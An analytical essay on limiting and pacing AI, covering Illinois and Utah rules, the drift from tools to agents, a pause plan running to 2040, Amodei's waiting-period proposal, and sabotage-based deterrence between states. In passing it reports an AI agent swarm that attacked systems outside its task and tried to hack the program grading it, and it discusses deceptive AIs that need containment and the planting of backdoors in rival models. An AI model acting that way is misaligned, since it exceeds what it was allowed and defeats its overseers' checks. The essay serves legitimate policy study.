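Some limits on AI's work are already law. In August 2025 Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The main reason was patient safety, though state officials also said the law would protect therapists' jobs. A California law in force since January 2025 lets health insurers use AI, but only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may decide that care is medically unnecessary, which gives patients a named person to hold accountable.

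Such rules can be contested, as they have been in driving. When Waymo began testing its self-driving cars in New York City in 2025, it had to keep a person behind the wheel, because state law requires a driver to have a hand on it. California legislators voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks. The truck drivers' union supported both bills, citing safety and jobs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them.

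Unions have won other limits by contract. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and secured a rule that AI output does not count as writing under their agreement, so studios cannot use it to cut a writer's credit or pay. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI. The contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, ratified in February 2025, forbids fully automated equipment and allows partly automated machines only with job protections.

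The reason for a limit affects how long the limit is likely to last. A rule based on safety becomes hard to defend once machines have a better safety record than people. Accountability is a more lasting reason, since a patient may want someone to answer for a decision even when the software is usually right. A rule that protects wages can survive any improvement in the technology, but only while the union has enough power to renew it, as the dockworkers' union will need to do when its contract expires in 2030.

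### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a controlled way to relax a limit on AI prescribing. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, so the pilot extends an earlier permission.

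The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 *Agreement* with Nolla relaxes some state rules for twelve months, and only for the services in Nolla's written proposal. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm or advertise the agreement as an endorsement. Either Nolla or the office's director can amend the proposal if all parties sign, so officials could widen the AI's role, within their legal powers, without a new vote in the legislature.

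This is more careful than letting oversight fade as people get used to the software, because the stages are public and officials can see the results before extending the pilot. But 500 patients is a small sample. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in a thousand, there would be about a 60% chance that the first 500 cases included none. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be reckless for drugs that can kill.

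### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then best known for evaluating charities, proposed what became a standard account of the difference between AI tools and agents. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the answer to a person, while an agent calculates the answer and then acts on it. For example, Google Maps suggests a route, while a self-driving car drives it. Karnofsky found this distinction reassuring because programmers can easily leave out the step of acting, though they can add it back just as easily.

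The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will become agents, partly for economic reasons. When software speeds up every part of a job except human approval, approval accounts for a growing share of the time and cost. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Human approval may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, people at first improved the computer's play, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

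Branwen's second reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which experiments to run, which data to study and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that must take what people give it. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. The evidence is mixed. Bengio notes that today's models get their encyclopedic knowledge mostly from imitating existing text, which requires no action. But companies then improve the models' reasoning through trial and error, which fits Branwen's account better.

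Suppose a property company receives 200 emails a day from tenants. An employee needs ten minutes for each, eight to write a reply and two to check it. The company buys a drafting assistant that writes replies in seconds. The employee now only has to check them, which makes the work five times faster but still takes almost seven hours a day. After a few months, she finds she changes one draft in fifty. Her manager lets the assistant send routine replies itself, and the employee reads only the complaints.

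Some of those replies promise repairs that someone has to approve. The manager nearly always accepts the assistant's recommendation, so she lets it approve any repair under $300. Next she lets it refuse repairs, and then decide how much of a departing tenant's deposit to keep. A tenant who loses $900 is now disputing the decision of a system that was first used to draft emails. The company has put an AI in charge of tenants' money without ever deciding to, through a series of steps that each saved money and were backed by a good record. It may have used the same model throughout.

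AI companies face the same incentives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. A limit on autonomy therefore has to withstand pressure from both buyers and sellers. Branwen accepts that regulation may slow or stop the shift toward agentic systems in some places, but expects the pressure to remain.

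If such a limit failed after some years, the result could be worse than having had none. *llms as a planning overhang* warns that tools would keep getting better at planning during a ban on agents, so whoever built an agent after the ban failed could give it all that planning ability at once. The post suggests that developing agents sooner and holding back planning tools might be safer, though this would bring forward the systems that Aguirre wants to prevent.

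### What the defenders can answer

Aguirre agrees that companies and governments have strong reasons to build autonomous AI, so he wants laws rather than relying on companies to restrain themselves. If the property company's system fell under his strict liability rules, its developer would share responsibility for every wrongly withheld deposit. The developer might then refuse to let the system decide such cases, or charge so much that paying an employee for the two minutes would be cheaper. Liability would do much less about errors that tenants never noticed.

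Drexler answers that human oversight is often worth the time it takes. People can set the aims, compare the options and watch the results without approving every step. This argument is convincing for designing a bridge, where a day of review is a small burden compared with a collapse, but less so for handling 200 emails a day.

Society does sometimes keep a person in place despite the cost. Regulators still require airlines to put two pilots in the cockpit, although automation does much of the flying. But an inspector can count pilots far more easily than he can check whether the employee still reads each email before clicking "approve", and a law could require her signature for years after she had stopped reading what she signed. Branwen sees signs of this in the American drone programme, where the pressure of work was slowly turning human operators into rubber stamps.

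### Which systems count as narrow

These proposals need a workable definition of the systems they would permit. Aguirre calls an AI narrow if its makers designed and trained it specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. AlphaFold clearly qualifies. A general model instructed to discuss only acne does not, because it could write software or give legal advice if someone changed the instructions. Many companies now build products this way, so a strict reading would deny the exemption to much of the industry. A loose reading would let a company make almost any model "narrow" by adding a paragraph of instructions.

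The exemption for passive systems has the same problem. Aguirre would withhold it from a system that could act on its own after modest modification. The drafting assistant needed only permission to use the company's email account to act on its own, so it may never have qualified, even when a person read every word it wrote. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also notes that a narrow system can be dangerous, and would put an expert virology AI in a stricter category.

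Laws about occupations avoid some of this by regulating the service instead of the model. Illinois only has to decide whether someone is offering therapy with a chatbot, not whether the chatbot is narrow. But people also confide in general chatbots that no one advertises as therapists, and a ban on offering therapy may not cover those conversations. Even many such laws would not stop a company from training a system with all three of Aguirre's properties, because they would control only what the company could sell the system to do.

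## The case for an agreed slowdown with a date to resume

Some people who fear superintelligence want governments to slow its development together and then let it continue, on a timetable agreed in advance. They doubt that any stop can last forever, so they want to plan how to use the extra time before it runs out. The most detailed plan of this kind would delay superintelligence until 2040. Some heads of AI companies have proposed much shorter delays, repeated each time a stronger model appears.

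### AI 2040: Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. The sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it suits them. A contributor explains the reasoning behind it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

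In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to regulate it jointly. The argument is that China would accept because it also fears losing control, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

Each government then has to find the other's chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies design and make them. Most existing ones sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. The authors expect to trace about 98.5%. Both countries would move these chips to sites that the other side could audit, and would stop new training runs while they prepared the monitoring equipment, which might take a year or two. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the equipment would initially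 cost under $10 billion.

The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If China owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s, it could hide 150,000 of them, enough to reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under three hours. The team estimates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain quite uncertain. The timetable depends partly on this estimate, because a secret project that needed only four years would succeed before the agreed pause had begun.

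Under Plan A, development resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell the models, and each country regulates its own companies. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. This ceiling targets the danger more directly than the MIRI draft's compute limit, but it is harder to apply because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Regulators would have to notice that a model was approaching the ceiling and stop its training in time.

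Under the plan, the ceiling stops rising in 2035. By then AIs match the best human experts, work faster and cost less. For about five years, huge numbers of them work on alignment and on most of the world's other problems. The plan relies on secured data centres to contain these AIs in case they are untrustworthy.

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. A billion AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people might do it in a few years, provided they were not deceiving anyone. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem" because the AIs must already be fairly trustworthy before people can rely on their advice on making AIs trustworthy. The plan is to contain the AIs, watch them closely, and use early results to find out which ones deserve more trust.

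Superintelligence follows in 2040, once both governments are very confident that their AIs are aligned. Before then, the governments give those AIs control over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, so that no president or general can start a war on a whim. People continue to make ordinary policy. This is an unusual way to make an agreement last, because it eventually gives the most dangerous powers to the technology the agreement was meant to restrain.

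The date to resume is not fixed. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely. It would then be an open-ended halt, which Plan A rejects on the grounds that any such agreement would probably collapse. It would also be more dangerous than a halt that began today, because the world would already contain millions of expert-level AIs.

Kokotajlo estimates a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures give a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but he considers the alternatives worse. He thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people.

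Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the plan is too permissive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him praising it as the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, while doubting that it would work. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He does see one way the plan could help, which is by producing evidence alarming enough to make world leaders shut everything down. His worry about motives is serious because, by 2040, governments and companies would have spent a decade preparing to resume, and the people judging whether it was safe would know that everyone was waiting for a yes.

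### Publishing the research

Plan A would require "total research transparency" from frontier companies. Anyone could see whatever a company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' conversations would remain secret.

The best argument for this is that companies are hard to inspect when they keep their research secret. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the testing organisation METR, describes METR's attempt to assess the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to tie each question to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. A friend of the author compared this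 to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners if they know of any unlocked doors.

If the research were open, outsiders could discover problems they had not thought to ask about. Engineers at rival companies could spot a breach and would have a good reason to report it. Regulators would not need to foresee every loophole, because they could see when a company followed the wording of a rule but ignored its purpose.

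But openness would also spread dangerous methods. A secret project with few chips could use every improvement the open projects published. People could apply some of the same improvements to models they had already downloaded. Governments cannot undo the publication of a method, though they can lower a compute limit that turns out to be too high.

One reply in the plan is that companies would have less reason to look for better methods if they could not keep them to themselves. Another is that regulators would steer companies towards progress through larger training runs, which inspectors can see. The first reply is doubtful. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 without any law requiring it, and a company can profit from being first even if rivals copy it within months. The second reply works for methods that are only useful on enormous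 clusters of chips, but it does little about a method that would let a few hundred chips do the work of many thousands.

The METR employee also concedes that the policy would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China, and so expects the world to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors.

### What would hold the deal together

Plan A tries to give everyone a reason to keep the agreement, and for voters that reason is a citizen's dividend. It starts in 2033 at $25,000 a year for each person and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The dividend replaces wages, since only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. It rises with the production of computing power, so voters have a strong interest in keeping the system that provides it.

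This would help protect the agreement but also make it harder to tighten. A president could probably extend the pause in capability, because new data centres could keep the dividend rising while the models stayed the same. Reducing the number of chips would be harder, because it would cut almost everyone's income.

The forecasts behind these payments are extreme, with the economy growing by about 85% a year as early as 2032–33. Mowshowitz considers them too optimistic but thinks the plan could still work with much slower growth. That may be true of the inspections and the ceiling, but slower growth is a bigger problem for the dividend, because people could lose their jobs before the money to support them arrived.

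Rapid growth could also break the agreement between the United States and China. If their economies started at the same size, and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. China might prefer to leave the deal long before that. Under the plan, countries would therefore cap their growth at one doubling a year.

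China also has better reasons to join Plan A than to stay in it. It joins largely because it is behind, but open research then helps it catch up, and it could keep what it had learned if it left. Once it has caught up, the deal would depend on China's fear of uncontrolled AI, its share of the growth, and the threat that its newest data centres would be destroyed if the deal broke down (the plan's term for this arrangement is "mutually assured compute destruction").

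Many critics think the plan trusts China too much or misjudges how hostile American politicians are to it. The plan's defenders point out that it assumes each side will cheat as much as it can. This assumption answers the charge of trusting China, but does not explain why either government would sign. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that governments may be able to see each other's chips and still refuse a deal. The essay is more hopeful about limited cooperation, such as advance notice, supervised access to civilian data centres, joint tests for particular dangers, and crisis hotlines.

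Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in six months. They could both be right if Chinese companies closed the gap quickly and then slowed because they had little left to copy. But by then the United States would have lost the lead that gave China a reason to negotiate.

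Kokotajlo expects a deal, once made, to look less like a treaty than like the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. Those two countries worked together while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project, which shows that rivals can cooperate without trust. But their alliance broke down within a few years of defeating their common enemy, so the example is less encouraging about how long such cooperation can last.

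### The industry's version

AI companies have come to a milder version of the same idea through their own use of AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, might make a loss of control more likely. It also said that any real slowdown would require agreement from several well-funded labs in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down.

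In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Someone who thought the present speed was safe could sign the letter as a precaution, so we cannot infer from the signatures how many employees want their own companies to slow down. The request is still useful because, if monitoring equipment takes a year or two to prepare, governments that wait for an emergency will not have it in time.

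On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

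He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good account of what a slowdown would be for. But it also implies that researchers learn most from models that are already somewhat dangerous, and people will be able to make the same argument about the next model.

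Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

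Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Instead he outlines a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as follows:

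- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block their training or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
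- No model could pass certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The last rule resembles Plan A's ceiling, but each company could pass a level once its own safeguards were ready. Under Plan A, two governments would raise the ceiling for everyone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before moving to the next level.

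The newest idea is the waiting period, which Amodei suggests should last 60–90 days. Suppose a company's research project would take 180 days with its old model and 90 with its new one. If the company had to use the old model for the first 90 days, it would complete half the work in that time, then finish the rest in 45 days with the new model. The project would take 135 days, a modest delay of 45 days compared with using the new model from the start.

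The rule would matter more if progress became extremely fast. With a 60-day wait, no more than about six models a year could each help to build the next. That would prevent the runaway process Amodei fears, in which each model improves its successor within days. But a company might avoid the wait by building a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. If the law exempted safety research, the company would also have an incentive to describe capabilities research as safety research.

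Ninety days is also very little time for a legislature. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. If evaluators found something alarming during the wait, Congress could hardly pass a new law before it ended. The regulator would need to hold the power to block the model beforehand, so that power matters more than the exact number of days.

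Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait of 14 days, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). In the example above, a 14-day wait would delay the project by only a week. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, and used the time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Parekh adds that it is moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work. These are real sacrifices for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, but Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

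Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, thinks all this is too weak. Amodei hopes that a leading company with high standards will get its competitors to raise theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own standards are "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's 14-day wait is some evidence for this view, because the company argues more publicly than any other for a wait of two or three months, but has so far been willing to wait only this long while its competitors are free not to wait.

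### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves, often by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says Amodei's plan is an obvious case. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments but the makers of small custom models cannot.

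The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most of the small models that Sacks has in mind. His argument is stronger for a start-up that wants to reach the frontier. The start-up would have to pay for evaluators and legal advice, and perhaps wait months to use its own best model, before it had many customers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. Sacks's objection would be much more convincing if the rules covered those models too.

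Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he opposes any rule that would protect AI companies from lawsuits if they had complied with regulations. A company trying to use the law to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both points.

Critics have also questioned Anthropic's timing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the June warning came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". Warnings about a product's power can attract investors. When Anthropic announced its delays on 30 November, its shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak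 evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delays to cost the company much.

None of this shows whether the proposed rules are good. A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as a maker of fire doors profits from fire codes. Karpf (2026) raises a more useful objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that government can change it, but he does not think the head of the leading company should set the pace for everyone. Giving a public regulator the power to block training would meet part of this objection. Until Congress creates such a regulator, Anthropic will set its own pace, and it can shorten or drop its 14-day wait whenever it chooses. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside the company.

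## Deterrence instead of agreement: the comparison with nuclear weapons

Plan A and the MIRI draft both depend on an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Some strategists think fear could produce much of the same restraint without one. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other throughout the Cold War, yet neither launched a nuclear attack, partly because each expected the other to destroy it in return. Governments that expected their rivals to wreck any attempt at superintelligence might hold back for a similar reason.

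### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither attacks. This requires weapons that an enemy cannot eliminate in one blow, which is why nuclear powers spread them among submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. Planners call this ability to retaliate a secure second-strike capability. Deterrence is also stronger because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for anything else, and because no gain is worth the loss of a country's major cities.

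The political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons changed conflict between countries in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. Before 1945, an invader usually had to defeat an army before it could threaten the people behind it. A nuclear missile can reach those people at once, and no country has a reliable defence. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it quite safe from invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads hardly change that. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so a weaker country can outbid a stronger one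 if it cares more about the outcome.

MAD has been less safe than this logic suggests. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that the Cold War order took decades to build and that the world survived close calls in its early years with a good deal of luck.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

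In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics. If only one country had superintelligence, it could invent weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the builders lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. Either way, rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. They would also have the means, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security.

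The proposal's forecast is that powerful states will sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. Its recommendation is that they make the threat explicit and orderly, so that it prevents a war instead of starting one. A reader could accept the forecast and still think the recommendation dangerous.

The main tool for keeping order is an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe attacks that gives the other side time to back down. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the steps China might take to stop an American project. It could start with cyberattacks on training runs, then secretly hire criminals to cut cables or damage power connections. It could go on to assassinate leading researchers, launch missiles at data centres, and finally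 use nuclear weapons, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would ruin electronics across much of the United States. Delaney considers the later steps much less likely.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. Under their proposal, companies would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Rivals would learn enough about each other's projects to avoid panicking, at first through spying and later through inspections. No country would fortify its data centres so heavily that sabotage became impossible.

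Under that last measure, a country would leave its most valuable new industry open to attack. Delaney adds that anyone who wants MAIM to succeed should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, because foreign governments need to see what the companies are doing. But a spy who can look at a frontier model may also be able to steal it, and the spy's government could then join the race it was supposed to prevent.

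### Deterring a project instead of an attack

MAD deters governments from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM must deter them from developing something new. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an earlier TIME essay for the general public by the people who proposed MAIM, said that a rival's bid for superintelligence should "provoke retaliation". In their later reply, Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

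| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Using nuclear weapons | Developing superintelligence alone |
| Visibility | An attack is unmistakable | Most progress happens inside companies |
| The line | Nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which companies approach by degrees |
| Cost to the offender | Its major cities | Delay, lost chips, possibly war |
| Who holds the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies, in the United States |

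The cost to the offender is the most serious weakness. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, observe that a country which gives up its AI project loses the project, and so does a country whose project is sabotaged. Trying and failing may therefore be little worse than never trying. A simple formula shows the problem. A government that cares only about the average outcome will race if

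(1 − p) × G > p × L.

Here p is the chance that sabotage stops the project, G is the value of winning, and L is how much worse it is to try and fail than to hold back. If L is zero, a state can expect to gain by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, L has to be more than a ninth of G to make racing worse on average than holding back. L is the destruction of the country under MAD, but it may be some ruined data centres under MAIM, where the proposal describes G as domination of the world.

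MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that the threat would have to extend beyond AI. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which makes a country regret the action even if it succeeds. Denial tends to be more stable. If sabotage can't reliably deny superintelligence to a rival, governments would have to threaten punishment, with a much higher risk of war. The essay acknowledges that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter a cautious government anyway. But leaders who thought their country's survival was at stake might not be cautious.

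Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop every project to be useful. A country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider harsher steps. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a race, but a weaker one that it would hold for decades.

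### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated recursive self-improvement. They think this would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. MIRI warns in its essay that the process might be too fast for anyone to respond, and that even if there is time, drawing the line at recursive self-improvement is dangerously late.

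A company could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. This objection has become more pressing since the two sides wrote because AI now helps to build its successors, as Amodei has warned, though people still take part. A government that waited for full automation might act too late, but acting now would mean attacking the ordinary work of a software company.

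Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. But a cyberattack that blacked out the country would be obvious once it had happened, whereas the last stage of automating research might look, from outside a laboratory, much like the stage before it.

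A model's abilities can also grow after training, as people find better ways to use it. If developers struggle to predict those abilities, foreign spies will do worse. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an essay in AI Frontiers, makes this difficulty its main objection. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks that a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead could be more dangerous than AGI.

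The original MAIM paper proposed threatening sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, since a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could start by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but other countries would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

AI also lacks the fairly clear division between civilian and military work that Joy saw in nuclear technology. The same chips can train a model for a call centre or for an army. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell the difference. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly distinct, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This might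 make some weapons easier to count, but it would do little about a civilian system that became dangerous by accident, which is one of the two dangers MAIM is meant to prevent.

MIRI would address this by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites and spies can detect those far more easily than they can detect an algorithm. But governments would then be threatening to attack while AI was still mostly useful and harmless, which amounts to imposing MIRI's halt by force.

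### Whether sabotage would work, and what it might start

Sabotaging an AI project is much less certain to work than destroying a city with nuclear missiles. Developers monitor a model closely while they train it, so they might notice an attack and return to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author has seen, which the author admits are a limited sample, the United States and China often sabotage each other in secret, and both continue to make progress at a slower pace.

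Missiles would do more damage, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy and hide before a strike. Destroying the chips might therefore leave the project's most valuable result intact. Delaney mentions a subtler method. China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the Americans might be afraid to use it for anything important. That could work even against a well-defended data centre, but if the Americans decided the claim was a bluff, a dangerous model would stay in use.

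MAD has worked without any government carrying out its threat, but under MAIM governments might have to attack repeatedly, on the territory of nuclear powers that have so far avoided any major direct war with one another. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government might attack because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create this danger even without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and better information would reduce it. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not end the race. But a leader who has publicly promised to attack under certain conditions will find it harder to back down when the evidence is doubtful.

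Countries that are far behind may be especially dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading projects or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that risk.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply a 42% chance that sabotage causes such a delay and about a 25% chance that it does and the United States then backs down. He thinks whether such a standoff would last for years depends mainly on each side's ability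 to check what the other is doing.

Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a government cannot fully pursue both MAIM and resilience. Resilience would give China less reason to attack, because an attack would achieve less. But resilience would also remove the main external check on an American company that was about to lose control of its own system.

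### Could the winner escape nuclear retaliation?

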